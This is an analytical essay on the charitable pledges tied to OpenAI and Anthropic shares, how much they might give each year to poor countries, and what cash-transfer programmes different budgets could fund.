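The largest single stake belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, the foundation owns 26 percent of the company and can appoint its board. OpenAI valued the stake at $130 billion in October 2025. By spring 2026, investors valued the whole company at about $850 billion, which would make the stake worth about $221 billion. OpenAI had not listed its shares by October 2026, so neither figure could be checked against a market price.

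The foundation already owns these shares, so no founder or investor can take back the gift. Its board decides how fast to spend them. In March 2026 the foundation promised $1 billion in grants over the next year (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*), or 0.5 to 0.8 percent of its stake, depending on the valuation. It had earlier committed $25 billion without giving a date. In 2024 it granted $7.6 million.

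The $1 billion is for health and life science research and for reducing AI's harm to jobs, the economy and children's mental health. It does not include cash for poor households. Some of the health money could still help them, since Jacob Trefethen, who is in charge of it, held a similar job at Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker that has funded work on malaria vaccines.

The law may eventually force the foundation to spend faster. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* that he expects the foundation to become a private foundation, which in the United States must pay out about 5 percent of its assets a year. Five percent of $221 billion is $11 billion, eleven times the planned grants. *$1 billion is not enough*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for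 moving sooner because if spending a tenth of the stake well is hard today, it will be much harder after the stake has grown many times over.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for a total of $93.5 billion (Anthropic 2026). The company keeps that money to fund its business. The charitable pledges concern other shares, which their holders still own.

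Anthropic itself pledged 5 percent of its shares, or 846.8 million, to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in October (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The shares closed at $119.68 in early December (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026), so the fund was worth about $101 billion.

The board is allowed but not required to add another 2 percent of the company each time its value rises 50 percent above a baseline. *"Voluntary, revocable"* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a report that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the first trigger near $124.50 a share. The December price was 4 percent below that. Two percent of the company would be about 340 million shares, worth about $42 billion at the trigger price.

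Anthropic set the fund up as a company that it wholly owns, so that it can switch between kinds of giving. The 5 percent payout rule for private foundations therefore doesn't apply. Anthropic has announced no timetable for spending, and it has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. The fund "might explore" large gifts to charities or direct payments to "specific populations". Those populations could in principle include villagers in Malawi, but Anthropic's example is workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

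### Employees and founders

About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares through a company programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. The news site TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged $23 billion and would draw about $53 billion in matching shares. At $119.68 a share, the pledged shares would be worth $29 billion and the matching shares $67 billion.

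Most holders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the offering, or until mid-May 2027, unless early results end the restriction sooner. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until then. Much of the money will probably pass through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let donors put in shares, take the tax deduction at once and recommend grants later. Donors can't take the gift back, but the law sets no deadline for the account to pay a working charity.

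Anthropic's seven founders have made the largest and least binding of the company's pledges, each promising 80 percent of their equity to philanthropy. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion. The number of pledged shares did not change, but their value rose from $79 billion in October, at the last private price, to $112 billion at the offer price and $162 billion in early December.

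In its share filing, Anthropic describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable" and not legally binding. The founders haven't chosen recipients or dates. They can sell some of their shares freely after about 180 days, and the rest by November 2027 at the latest. They would lose little power by giving, because under the company's rules a founder who keeps 2 percent of his or her shares keeps a say in how the founders' controlling vote is cast.

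| Pledge | Value | When shares can move | Can the giver back out? | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, 26% of OpenAI | $130–221 billion | No public price by October 2026 | No, the foundation owns the stake | Health research, AI's effects on jobs and children |
| Anthropic's fund, 846.8 million shares | $101 billion | No timetable announced | Anthropic owns the fund and controls its spending | Undecided; charities or direct payments |
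| Employees and company match, about 800 million shares | $96 billion | Mostly by mid-May 2027 | Not once the shares are in a charitable account | Donors choose |
| Founders, about 1.35 billion shares | $162 billion | Partly in May 2027, fully by November 2027 | Yes | Undecided |

The Anthropic rows use the December price and add up to $359 billion. The shares traded at $73.85 at one point in the last week of November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). At that price the same pledges were worth $221 billion. Their value rose by about $137 billion in little more than a week, and it could fall as fast. That increase is most of what the main donor governments gave in aid in all of 2025.

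### Ransohoff's estimate

The best-known estimate of what these pledges mean for yearly giving comes from Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, who published it in May 2026. Her range is $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Africa Jobs Fund's *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa* reproduces the arithmetic behind the lower figure:

| Source | Calculation | Assets |
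|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $850 billion × 26% | About $220 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | $900 billion × 13% × 80% | About $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees, with matching | Scaled up from an older estimate | About $60 billion |
| Total | | $370 billion |
| Spending in a year | $370 billion × 10% | $37 billion |

Ransohoff's estimate leaves out Anthropic's fund, which the company announced five months after she wrote. She also assumed that the founders held 13 percent of the company, while the share counts in the filing imply about 10 percent. The rise in Anthropic's price changes the total much more than either of these. With the December price and OpenAI valued at $850 billion, the pledges come to $580 billion, and her rate of 10 percent a year would give $58 billion annually.

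Reaching $100 billion at the same rate would take $1 trillion, and the pledges could come close to that. *AI billionaires could drive African aid surge* (Akwagyiram, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was aiming for a stock market value of around $2 trillion. At that valuation, the foundation's stake would be worth $520 billion, and all the pledges together about $880 billion.

Her count leaves out some donors. The Africa Jobs Fund mentions OpenAI's employees, early Anthropic investors such as Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, and staff at trading firms such as Jane Street, which had $40 billion in trading revenue in 2025. None of them has made a public pledge comparable to that of Anthropic's founders.

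### Will donors spend a tenth each year?

The estimate depends as much on the payout rate, the share of a charitable fund's assets spent in a year, as on the assets themselves. Ransohoff chose 10 percent because foundations pay out 5 to 9 percent on average and donor-advised funds 20 to 25 percent. Berger thinks a rate near 10 percent is "not a crazy assumption", since these donors may want to spend faster than earlier ones. He is less sure about the total, which depends on two volatile companies, and he warns that the early years are the hardest to predict.

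Reich doubts the rate. He says that even in earlier waves of wealth, when there were prominent campaigns for giving, the rich gave away only about 1 to 1.5 percent a year. He also distrusts the average for donor-advised funds, because the firms that run them don't publish figures for each account. If two of ten equal account holders give away everything in a year and the other eight give nothing, the average is 20 percent. A busy 30-year-old engineer who wants to think before giving could easily be one of the eight, and the firm earns fees for as long as the money stays in the account.

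The two rates differ partly because they measure different things. Reich's 1.5 percent is giving as a share of private wealth, which includes money that founders have only promised to give. Ransohoff's 10 percent applies to money already in a charitable fund, which includes the OpenAI stake and the employees' accounts. It is far from clear which rate fits Anthropic's fund, because the company owns it and has no duty to spend it.

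*Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* also questions whether founders and employees will honour promises they made before their companies went public. There is no good way to put a probability on this. The founders have repeated the pledge in a legal filing, so breaking it would be embarrassing, but a long fall in the share price could reduce what they feel able to give.

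Reich also gives a reason donors might spend faster than expected. Many people at these companies think AI will make the world extremely rich within 10 or 20 years. If they are right, a dollar given now does more good than a dollar given later, when fewer people will need it. Donors who act on this belief would spend all their funds quickly. The OpenAI Foundation's planned grants don't yet follow that pattern.

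A 10 percent rate would also make it hard to fund a long programme of monthly payments. A fund that spends a tenth of its assets each year needs its remaining shares to grow in value by 11 percent a year to keep its yearly spending constant. If the share price stays flat, a fund that gives away $37 billion in the first year gives away $14 billion in the tenth. If the board sets each year's budget from the current share price, a fall like the one from $119.68 to $73.85 would cut the budget by 38 percent.

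Selling the shares is a smaller obstacle, because ten percent of the Anthropic pledges is about $36 billion a year, well under half of what investors paid for new shares in the November offering.

### The share for poor countries

Charitable giving in the United States totals about $600 billion a year, and most of it stays in the country. Anthropic's early gifts follow the same pattern. The company has promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area, $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on work, and $150 million for placing young workers in nonprofits. Berger expects giving to grow fastest in AI safety, where the new donors know the field and think the stakes are highest.

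Poor countries also have reason to expect more from AI fortunes than from earlier ones. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where a dollar does the most good. It favours AI safety and global health, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). In 2021 about 44 percent of the movement's funding went to global health and development. The Africa Jobs Fund guesses that the share is now nearer 30 percent, because AI safety has grown. Coefficient Giving works on both causes, and Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes it as one of the two main channels for the new money. But its CEO, Alexander Berger, expects well under half of the new donors' money to follow the advice of groups like his.

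The Center for Global Development (CGD) assumes "optimistically" that 33 percent of the new giving goes to global development. Ransohoff estimates the new giving at $37 billion a year, and a third of that is a little over $12 billion. That is close to what France gave in aid in 2025, or about 3 percent of the combined national income of the world's low-income countries. It would replace less than a quarter of what donor governments cut from aid that year.

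The Africa Jobs Fund assumes that half of the donors care about global development and give 30 percent of their money to it, which is 15 percent of the total. If the total is $50 billion a year, that comes to $7.5 billion, and the fund expects two thirds of it, or $5 billion, to go to sub-Saharan Africa. Foreign charities gave the region about the same amount in 2020, so private giving would roughly double. Governments in the region spent about $430 billion that year.

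Neither figure is based on a survey of donors. Both organisations want the money to go to development, and the Africa Jobs Fund hopes to manage some of it, so their guesses are more likely to be too high than too low.

Cash transfers would then compete with other uses of the money. CGD made its $12 billion estimate in an article that argues for spending billions on new vaccines. Its *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively* lists cash alongside vaccination, treatment for severely malnourished children and better teaching. Effective altruists pay close attention to the cost of saving a life, and cash costs more per life saved than the best health programmes.

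#### Who could deliver it

CGD points out that several large charities already spend $1 billion or more a year, and that the World Bank's trust funds, which pool donors' money for a stated purpose, paid out $26.6 billion in 2025, 42 percent more than the year before. It cites these figures in response to some donors' worry that nobody could spend so much well. GiveDirectly spent about $100 million on its international programmes in 2024 and says it could deliver $1.4 billion within a few years. A donor who wanted to give away more than that in cash would also need governments, the World Bank or new organisations to pay people.

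Money that reaches a government can also go unspent. Akwagyiram cites the president of the Democratic Republic of Congo, who said that his country had failed to use $8.3 billion committed by its development partners because of delays and poor management. Akwagyiram worries more that African governments, which have started to pay for more of their own health services since the aid cuts, will come to depend on foreigners again. Sending cash directly to people's phones avoids the first problem, but households, like ministries, would be hurt if a donor suddenly stopped paying.

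### Windfall clauses

The pledges depend on a few hundred or a few thousand people, and some researchers want a claim on AI profits that doesn't rely on generosity. The earliest detailed plan is the Windfall Clause, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. An AI company would sign a contract now to give away part of its profits if they ever passed a very high threshold, such as 1 percent of world GDP.

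Companies give up little by making this promise now, because the threshold is so far off. It is one percent of world GDP, or roughly $1.2 trillion a year, while Anthropic's revenue, before any costs, was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If a company that had promised a fifth of its profit above the threshold one day made $1.3 trillion, it would owe $20 billion that year. At $1.2 trillion it would owe nothing, so it would have good reason to claim another $100 billion in costs.

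Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which studies how to share AI wealth, lists such weaknesses in *The Missing Institution*. Companies can shift profits abroad, hide them or reinvest them, and a company near the threshold can put off crossing it for years. The profits may also end up with chipmakers, cloud providers or ordinary firms that use AI to replace staff, none of which would have signed.

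### A global dividend

Yelizarova herself proposes a global dividend, a regular payment to every person in the world from a fund that owns part of the AI economy. She argues that people have a claim to it because companies built AI from public data and shared knowledge. The payments could begin in the poorest communities and spread as the fund grew.

Existing dividends show that the security of a payment depends on its legal basis. Alaska pays each resident about $1,000 to $2,000 a year from oil revenue, and the state can cut the payment when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino income, and tribal law protects the payment. Each scheme serves one community with one government, but a worldwide fund would need someone to decide who runs it, who counts as a member and which court hears complaints.

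A fund that paid out 4 percent of its assets each year would need about $2 trillion to give each of the 811 million extremely poor people $100 a year. That is more than three times all current pledges.

There are several ways to fill such a fund, and each depends on a different group agreeing:

| Proposal | Who would have to agree | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI companies, by contract | Companies can keep reported profits below the threshold |
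| Shares in AI companies for a public fund | Companies or their home governments, early on | Nobody knows which firms will earn the profits |
| Fee on firms that replace many workers with AI | AI companies, as a condition of selling access, and their customers | One company that refuses to charge it wins the customers |
| Tax on AI profits or capital income, partly paid abroad | The governments of countries where the profits arise | Those governments have their own voters to look after |

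Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a version of the share fund in 2021. Large companies would give equity to a public fund, which would make yearly payments to all US citizens, so a farmer in Malawi would get nothing. Any such fund is probably most likely to pay only its own country's citizens, because the government that can order companies to hand over shares is elected by those citizens.

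The same problem is worse for taxes. If AI replaces many workers, governments will collect less income tax just as more people need help. A finance minister with money from a new AI tax would have to compensate laid-off voters at home first. Berger points out that the people who benefit from malaria vaccines can't vote in American elections and have no representative to call, and the same is true of people in poor countries who would receive cash.

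If AI added $5 trillion a year to donor countries' incomes and their governments gave 0.26 percent of it as aid, the same share of income as in 2025, poor countries would get $13 billion a year. That is in the same range as the estimates for private giving, but it assumes that governments stop cutting aid.

Yelizarova argues that crises change what governments will accept. Industrialisation led to public schools and pensions, and the Second World War led to the World Bank and the IMF. Governments might also send money abroad to keep up demand for what their companies sell. Such transfers could happen, but a budget for the next five years can't include them.

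### Why growth alone may not do it

If AI makes the whole world much richer, poor families might gain without any transfer, but how much they gain depends on where the machines are and who owns them. Most of the world's people live in the Global South outside China, yet PwC, a consultancy, projected in 2017 that the region would get only $1.7 trillion, or 11 percent, of the $15.7 trillion AI would add to world output by 2030. The projection is old and rough, and 2030 is now close, but the reasons for the uneven split still apply.

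In a simple growth model, a boom in one country can draw investment away from others and lower their output. Suppose investors can put their money anywhere and earn 8 percent a year. Better automation then raises the return in the United States to 10 percent, and investors move $20 trillion there from other countries. Output in the United States rises by $2 trillion a year, more than 6 percent of its GDP. Output elsewhere falls by $1.6 trillion a year because that money no longer pays for factories and equipment in those countries. World output rises by $0.4 trillion, about a third of one percent.

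In this model, investors everywhere gain because their money earns more. Workers outside the United States have less equipment to work with, and their wages fall. The extremely poor own no shares in American data centres, so they would feel only the fall in wages. Even that might be small for them, as little foreign investment reaches a village in rural Malawi today. The greater loss could be future jobs. Yelizarova points out that many countries hoped to grow by using cheap labour to make goods for export, and robots may undercut even very low wages.

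The model leaves out the ways AI could spread. A farmer with a phone may get better crop advice, a clinic without a doctor may get better diagnoses, and imported goods may cost less. These gains don't require anyone in the country to own AI. If they raised output equally everywhere, the result would be very different from the model's, and real outcomes probably lie between the two.

Growth that raised everyone's consumption at the same rate would take a long time to lift the poorest out of extreme poverty. The average extremely poor person consumes $1.95 a day and would need 54 percent more to reach the $3.00 poverty line. If AI made everyone 10 percent richer, that person would have about $2.15. An extra 1 percent of growth a year would take 43 years to close the gap, and an extra 3 percent would take nearly 15. Assuming equal growth rates is generous, since the extremely poor have lost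 ground over the past decade.

### Three yearly sums

A budget for poor countries can therefore include only the pledged money. The yearly amount is the assets multiplied by the payout rate and by the share that goes to poor countries.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $130 billion (October 2025 value) | $221 billion (company worth $850 billion) | $520 billion (company worth $2 trillion) |
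| Anthropic share price | $73.85 | $119.68 | $119.68 |
| Anthropic's fund | $63 billion | $101 billion | $101 billion |
| Employees and match | $59 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| Founders | Nothing | $81 billion (half the pledge) | $162 billion (all of it) |
| Total assets | About $250 billion | About $500 billion | About $880 billion |
| Payout rate | 1.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Share for poor countries | 10% | 15% | 33% |
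| **Yearly sum for poor countries** | **About $0.4 billion** | **About $3.8 billion** | **About $29 billion** |

The low payout rate is Reich's figure for how much the wealthy give. That rate may be too low for money already in charitable hands, though the OpenAI Foundation currently plans to pay out even more slowly. The middle rate is the minimum for private foundations, and the high rate is Ransohoff's. For the share that goes to global development, the middle column uses the Africa Jobs Fund's 15 percent, which assumes that half of donors care about global development and give it 30 percent. The low column keeps the 30 percent but assumes that only a third of donors care. The high column uses CGD's optimistic share of one third.

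Of the low values, the one for the payout rate reduces the yearly sum most. Lowering the rate from 5 to 1.5 percent, with everything else at its middle value, cuts the sum from $3.8 billion to $1.1 billion. Using only the low value for assets would leave $1.9 billion, and using only the low share for poor countries would leave $2.5 billion. Of the high values, the one for poor countries' share raises the sum slightly more than the others. If they received a third of the giving instead of 15 percent, the sum would rise to about $8 billion, while doubling the payout rate would raise it to $7.5 billion.

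The high and low sums are both unlikely, because all three numbers would have to be high together or low together. The numbers could still move together to some extent, since donors whose shares have just doubled may feel freer to spend.

All three sums cover every kind of help, from vaccines to schools, and households would receive only part of the money as cash. The founders' shares become available at the end of 2027, so the middle sum is unlikely to arrive in full before 2028. If donors sent $29 billion a year, all of it to low-income countries, it would equal about 7 percent of those countries' combined income. For Malawi, that share of income would be roughly $1 billion a year at the official exchange rate.

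## What payments different AI budgets could buy

Ending extreme poverty with cash transfers would cost more each year than rich countries' total aid. A single $1,000 payment to every extremely poor household would cost less than one year of those transfers, but most recipients would still be poor afterwards. Likely AI budgets are much smaller than either sum.

### The yearly bill for ending extreme poverty

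The cheapest possible programme would give each poor person exactly what they lack to reach the poverty line. The total needed, called the poverty gap, was only about 0.08 percent of world GDP in 2023, measured against the old line of $2.15 a day. Nobody can run such a programme, because governments don't know what each household consumes. Consumption surveys typically reach between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of a country's people. Interviewing everyone would be very expensive, and paying people according to their answers would give them a reason to understate what they consume.

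Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), in *What Would It Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, estimated the cost of a programme that sets payments using only information officials can check. They used national surveys from 23 countries, home to half of the world's extremely poor people. The surveys record each household's consumption alongside visible facts, such as the number of children, the building materials of the house and the distance to a market. The researchers trained neural networks on 60 percent of the households in each country to estimate how much consumption varies among households that look alike. They used the results to set a payment for each kind of household, then tested the payments on the other 40 percent.

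Suppose the incomes of people in similar households are spread evenly between $1.15 and $3.15 a day. Half of them fall below the $2.15 poverty line, by 50 cents on average, so the poverty gap averaged over the whole group is 25 cents per person per day. Because officials can't tell which half is poor, the programme has to pay everyone 98 cents a day, about four times the gap, to bring 99 percent of the group to at least $2.15. Information that narrows the range of possible incomes makes the programme cheaper.

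The table shows the yearly cost of different methods of cutting poverty in the 23 countries from 12 percent to 1 percent. A universal payment of $2.15 a day would end it completely.

| Method | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Pay each person's exact shortfall (impossible in practice) | $31 billion |
| Vary the payment by household characteristics | $170 billion |
| Pay one fixed amount per country to eligible households | $243 billion |
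| Predict each household's consumption and pay $2.15 a day to those below a cutoff | About $290 billion |
| Pay everyone in a country the same amount, set country by country | About $330 billion |
| Pay everyone $2.15 a day | About $890 billion |

The best feasible method costs 5.5 times the reduction in the poverty gap and 19 percent as much as paying everyone. The advantage of targeting depends on how many people are poor. In Malawi, where 70 percent of people were below the old poverty line, paying everyone costs little more than the best targeted programme. In Indonesia, where poor people are few and hard to find, the best programme costs almost 14 times the poverty gap.

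Using the old poverty line, Sahoo and colleagues estimate a worldwide cost of $318 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of world GDP. They extrapolated from the 23 countries by assuming that targeting becomes less efficient as poverty gets rarer, which fits their data well. On the current $3.00 line, the cost for the 23 countries rises from $170 billion to $268 billion, and CGD puts the world total at roughly $500 billion, nearly half a percent of world GDP.

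These sums cover only the transfers. The researchers assume that families could spend everything they receive, would earn the same as before and would gain nothing from their neighbours' spending. If transfers raise earnings, as many trials found, the true cost is lower. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly, but these assumptions don't favour cash transfers.

This cost would recur every year because each payment covers only that year's shortfall. Families move above and below the line, so officials would need new surveys to keep the payments accurate. A fund that paid out 4 percent of its assets a year would need about $8 trillion, nearly 14 times the current value of all the AI pledges, to provide $318 billion.

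Some of the countries could fund their own transfers. India's would cost $17 billion a year, half a percent of its GDP. But Malawi's would cost $4.3 billion a year, about a third of its GDP and more than twice its government's revenue. A foreign budget of $12 billion a year would just about cover Malawi, Niger, Rwanda and Togo at the old poverty line.

### One payment to every poor household

A lump sum would cost less but offer recipients less. If the 811 million extremely poor people live in families of five, they form about 160 million households. A one-time payment of $1,000 to each, at a total cost of $1,200 per household, would take about $190 billion.

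The $200 for delivery is realistic, if slightly cautious. GiveDirectly's *What happens to your donation?* reports that 87 percent of a donation reaches recipients, so each $1,000 delivered costs $1,150, not counting fundraising. GiveWell uses 85 percent, with a likely range of 80 to 90 percent, which puts the cost between $1,110 and $1,250. The Happier Lives Institute (2024), a charity evaluator focused on well-being, calculated $1,221 from GiveDirectly's expenses between 2012 and 2019. Small or complicated programmes cost more. In three pilots that add bridges, business grants or a focus on young adults, GiveDirectly expects to pass on 65 to 78 percent of the budget.

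Inflation makes a bigger difference. The $1,000 that Kenyan families received in the mid-2010s equals about $1,400 today, adjusted for US inflation. Kenyan prices have risen faster than American ones, but a dollar now buys about 130 shillings instead of 87, so adjusting for Kenyan prices and the exchange rate gives a slightly smaller sum. A $1,400 payment would cost about $1,680 including delivery, and the worldwide total would be about $270 billion.

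Relative to what families live on, though, $1,000 is still a larger payment in poorer countries than the Kenyan one was. GiveWell estimates that recipients in Rwanda consume $533 PPP per person a year and that a $1,100 transfer is worth $715 PPP per person, or about 16 months of consumption. The Kenyan payment was worth about nine months. About $600 would give a Rwandan family the same share of a year's consumption. A donor who wanted to match the Kenyan payment's relative size could therefore pay more in Kenya than in Rwanda.

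The $190 billion estimate also depends on donors being able to identify the poor households. GiveDirectly avoids most of that problem by paying everyone in villages where it expects more than 80 percent of people to be extremely poor. If a fifth of recipients everywhere were not poor, the total would be $240 billion. In countries such as India, few villages are that poor, so a programme would have to choose which households within a village to pay.

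CGD suggests spending a similar one-off sum on graduation programmes, which combine an asset such as livestock with coaching and a small allowance. Covering every extremely poor person would cost about $212 billion, at $250 each. In most places studied, each dollar spent produced between $1.30 and $4.30 of extra consumption. In pooled cash trials, each dollar produced about 80 cents over four years after administrative costs, though that figure leaves out any later gains. Graduation programmes need staff who visit families for many months, which makes them much harder to expand quickly than phone payments.

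### What each budget pays for

The table compares lump sums with monthly payments for five yearly budgets, assuming that donors spend the whole budget on cash transfers. The monthly payment is $45 per household, the amount two adults received in the Kenyan basic income trial. This comes to about $650 per household a year, including delivery costs in the same proportion as for the lump sum.

| Yearly budget | Lump sums a year | Years to pay 160 million households once | Households on monthly payments |
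|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.8 million | 192 | 1.5 million |
| $3.8 billion | 3.2 million | 51 | 5.8 million |
| $12 billion | 10 million | 16 | 18 million |
| $33 billion | 27.5 million | 6 | 51 million |
| $100 billion | 83 million | 2 | 154 million |

The first budget matches the proposed Brookings trial, and the second is the middle estimate of AI giving to poor countries. The $12 billion and $33 billion budgets are about a third of Ransohoff's lower and upper estimates of all AI giving, respectively. The $100 billion budget would require all of her upper estimate to go to poor households, so it is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

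Monthly payments reach more households at any one time, but the same households need the money again the next year. Paying all 160 million households $45 a month would cost about $104 billion a year. For a family of five at Kenyan prices, that payment is worth about 55 cents PPP per person a day, roughly half the average shortfall from the $3.00-a-day poverty line.

A smaller budget could still cover a whole country or region. By GiveWell's count, 18.6 million households lived below the old extreme poverty line in the five countries where GiveDirectly runs its main programme: Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique, Rwanda and Uganda. Paying each of them once would cost about $22 billion. A budget of $12 billion a year would cover that in less than two years, and $3.8 billion a year would cover it in about six. GiveDirectly had paid lump sums to about 406,000 households in those countries, or one for every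 46 in extreme poverty.

Malawi alone has 3.2 million of these households, and giving each one a lump sum would cost about $3.8 billion, the whole middle budget for one year. Bringing nearly everyone in Malawi up to even the old poverty line would cost $4.3 billion every year. The one-off payment would be far cheaper over a decade, but sending it all in one year would create an inflow of more than a quarter of Malawi's GDP, which carries currency risks.

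### If the gains fade

The number of years in the table matters only if early recipients keep their gains while later ones wait. With $12 billion a year, donors would need 16 years to reach the last family. If the gains lasted four years, the families paid in the first year would lose them 12 years before the programme finished.

| How long a family's gain lasts | Families ahead at any time on $12 billion a year | Yearly budget to keep all 160 million ahead |
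|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 million | $96 billion |
| 4 years | 40 million | $48 billion |
| 7 years | 70 million | $27 billion |
| 10 years | 100 million | $19 billion |

The follow-up evidence is consistent with more than one row of the table. Kenyan recipients were still better off than non-recipients three to seven years later, while Ugandan recipients had lost most of their advantage by the ninth year. Even in Kenya, the lasting gain closed only about a sixth of the average gap to the poverty line.

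GiveWell takes a position between the two. It assumes that families spend about 60 percent of the money in the first year and that smaller gains over the next nine years add up to 1.3 times the first year's gain. On those assumptions, each dollar transferred produces about $1.30 of extra consumption over the decade. GiveWell would raise its overall rating of cash by roughly a third to a half if it accepted the unpublished Kenyan results in full, but it is giving them little weight until other economists have reviewed them.

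A lower multiplier would not change the households and years in the table, but other families would gain much less. A $12 billion budget delivers $10 billion to recipients. With the 2.5 multiplier measured in Siaya, local output would rise by $25 billion. Under GiveWell's method, 70 percent of that, or $17.5 billion, would go to people other than the recipients. If the multiplier were 1 and the recipients' own gains stayed the same, only $2.5 billion would go to other people. GiveWell's uncertainty about the benefit to other people is enough to move its rating of cash in Rwanda between 2.3 and 3.9 times its benchmark.

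If a programme eventually pays every poor family in a country, most of a recipient's neighbours are recipients too. The multiplier then adds to the gains of the same families that got the cash, so a low multiplier would leave more of them below the poverty line.

### Few large payments or many small ones

With $12 billion a year, a donor could pay 10 million households $1,000 each or more than 30 million households $250 each. Delivery costs slightly favour larger payments, because finding and enrolling a household costs the same whatever the payment. In GiveDirectly's first Kenyan trial, this work made up a little under half of the cost of delivering $1,000. The table applies the same proportion to today's delivery cost of $200.

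| Payment | Cost with delivery | Households a year on $12 billion | Cash they receive in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $201 | 60 million | $6.0 billion |
| $250 | $368 | 33 million | $8.2 billion |
| $500 | $645 | 19 million | $9.3 billion |
| $1,000 | $1,200 | 10 million | $10.0 billion |
| $2,000 | $2,310 | 5 million | $10.4 billion |

When payments are $100, half the budget goes to delivery. Raising payments above $500 saves very little more on delivery, so the choice of size above that point depends on what families do with the money.

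Trials that varied payment size disagree about whether a fixed budget does more in small or large payments. If families responded as they did in the first Kenyan trial, spending $12 billion on $300 payments would add about $850 million PPP a month to consumption, while $1,000 payments would add $510 million. If they responded as they did in Malawi, the same budget would do far more in large payments. When Crosta and colleagues pooled the evidence, the gain per dollar hardly changed with payment size, so the main argument for larger payments is their lower delivery cost.

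If small and large payments produce equal gains per dollar, donors have good reason to spread the money across more households. An extra $100 means more to a family living on $1,000 a year than to one living on $2,000, and a family that has already received $1,000 is better off than a neighbour who has received nothing. This favours payments of about $500 to $1,000 per household, with second payments only after others have had their first. The argument changes if a country's own trials show that a larger sum produces gains a smaller one can't, as the Malawian trial suggests. GiveDirectly's pilots of different payment sizes in Malawi may soon give donors better evidence.

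Sharing $12 billion among 160 million households comes to $75 each, and the cost of finding and enrolling them would leave almost nothing to hand out. Reaching everyone has political appeal, but on this budget a government would have to do it by paying different families in different years.

### Paying from shares that rise and fall

Funding that depends on share prices is better suited to lump sums than to monthly payments. GiveDirectly usually sends 20 to 30 percent of the transfer first and the rest a month later, so its commitment to each family lasts about a month. If the shares fall, the donor pays fewer families the next year, but families who have already received money keep it.

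Anthropic's shares would fall by 38 percent if they returned to their November low. If the fund behind a $12 billion budget fell by the same share, the next year's budget would be $7.4 billion. With lump sums, 6.2 million families would get their payment that year instead of 10 million, and the other 3.8 million would wait. With monthly payments, the donor would have to drop 7 million of its 18 million families or cut everyone's payment from $45 to $28. Those families may have taken a loan or started a child in secondary school because they expected the money.

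A donor who wants to promise 12 years of payments should set the money aside at the start. At 4 percent interest, a fund needs about $6,100 in safe assets to pay one household $45 a month for 12 years and cover delivery. With $12 billion a year, the donor could therefore enrol about 2 million households in the first year, compared with 18 million if it paid them from each year's income. If it enrolled another 2 million each year, about 24 million would be receiving payments by the twelfth year. A fall in share prices would reduce the number of new households but would not affect payments to those already enrolled.

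To set money aside, the donor has to sell shares and buy bonds, giving up any later rise in the shares. Many AI company employees expect such a rise, so they may prefer to keep the shares and pay as they go. A compromise is to base each year's budget on the fund's average value over three years. After a 38 percent fall, the budget would drop by 13 percent in the first year and reach the full cut only in the third. This slows the cuts but doesn't prevent them, so it is a poor basis for a 12-year promise.

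Lump-sum programmes also need fairly stable funding, because they employ field staff and sign contracts with phone companies. The Next Web (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving described its $1 billion for GiveWell's recommended charities as a one-off surge rather than a new baseline. A charity that hires thousands of people for a surge may have to lay them off a year later. CGD recommends multi-year contracts so that organisations can lower their costs by growing. A donor could guarantee a minimum budget for three years from money already in bonds and add to it when share prices are high.

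Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, warn of the opposite problem, in which the money never leaves the fund. Nick Allardice works for GiveDirectly and David Goldberg founded Founders Pledge, which advises donors, so both want donors to give sooner. They note that part of what donor-advised funds pay out goes to other donor-advised funds, so the usual payout statistics include some money that hasn't reached a charity that uses it.

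### Cash against health programmes

Donors could do more good per dollar by funding some programmes other than cash, according to GiveWell's estimates. GiveWell's benchmark is the good done by doubling the consumption of a person at the old poverty line for a year, which costs about $330. Its latest comparison, updated in September 2026, rates GiveDirectly's cash at three to four times this benchmark, and it generally funds only programmes that it rates at six times or more. It estimates that its 2025 grants averaged about 16 times the benchmark, which is four or five times as much good per dollar as cash.

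The gap is large because a few dollars of malaria medicine can save a child's life, while $1,000 transfers go to many households with no child in danger. GiveWell estimates that lives saved account for only about 8 percent of the benefit of cash in Rwanda, even though it counts half of the fall in child deaths found in the Kenyan trial.

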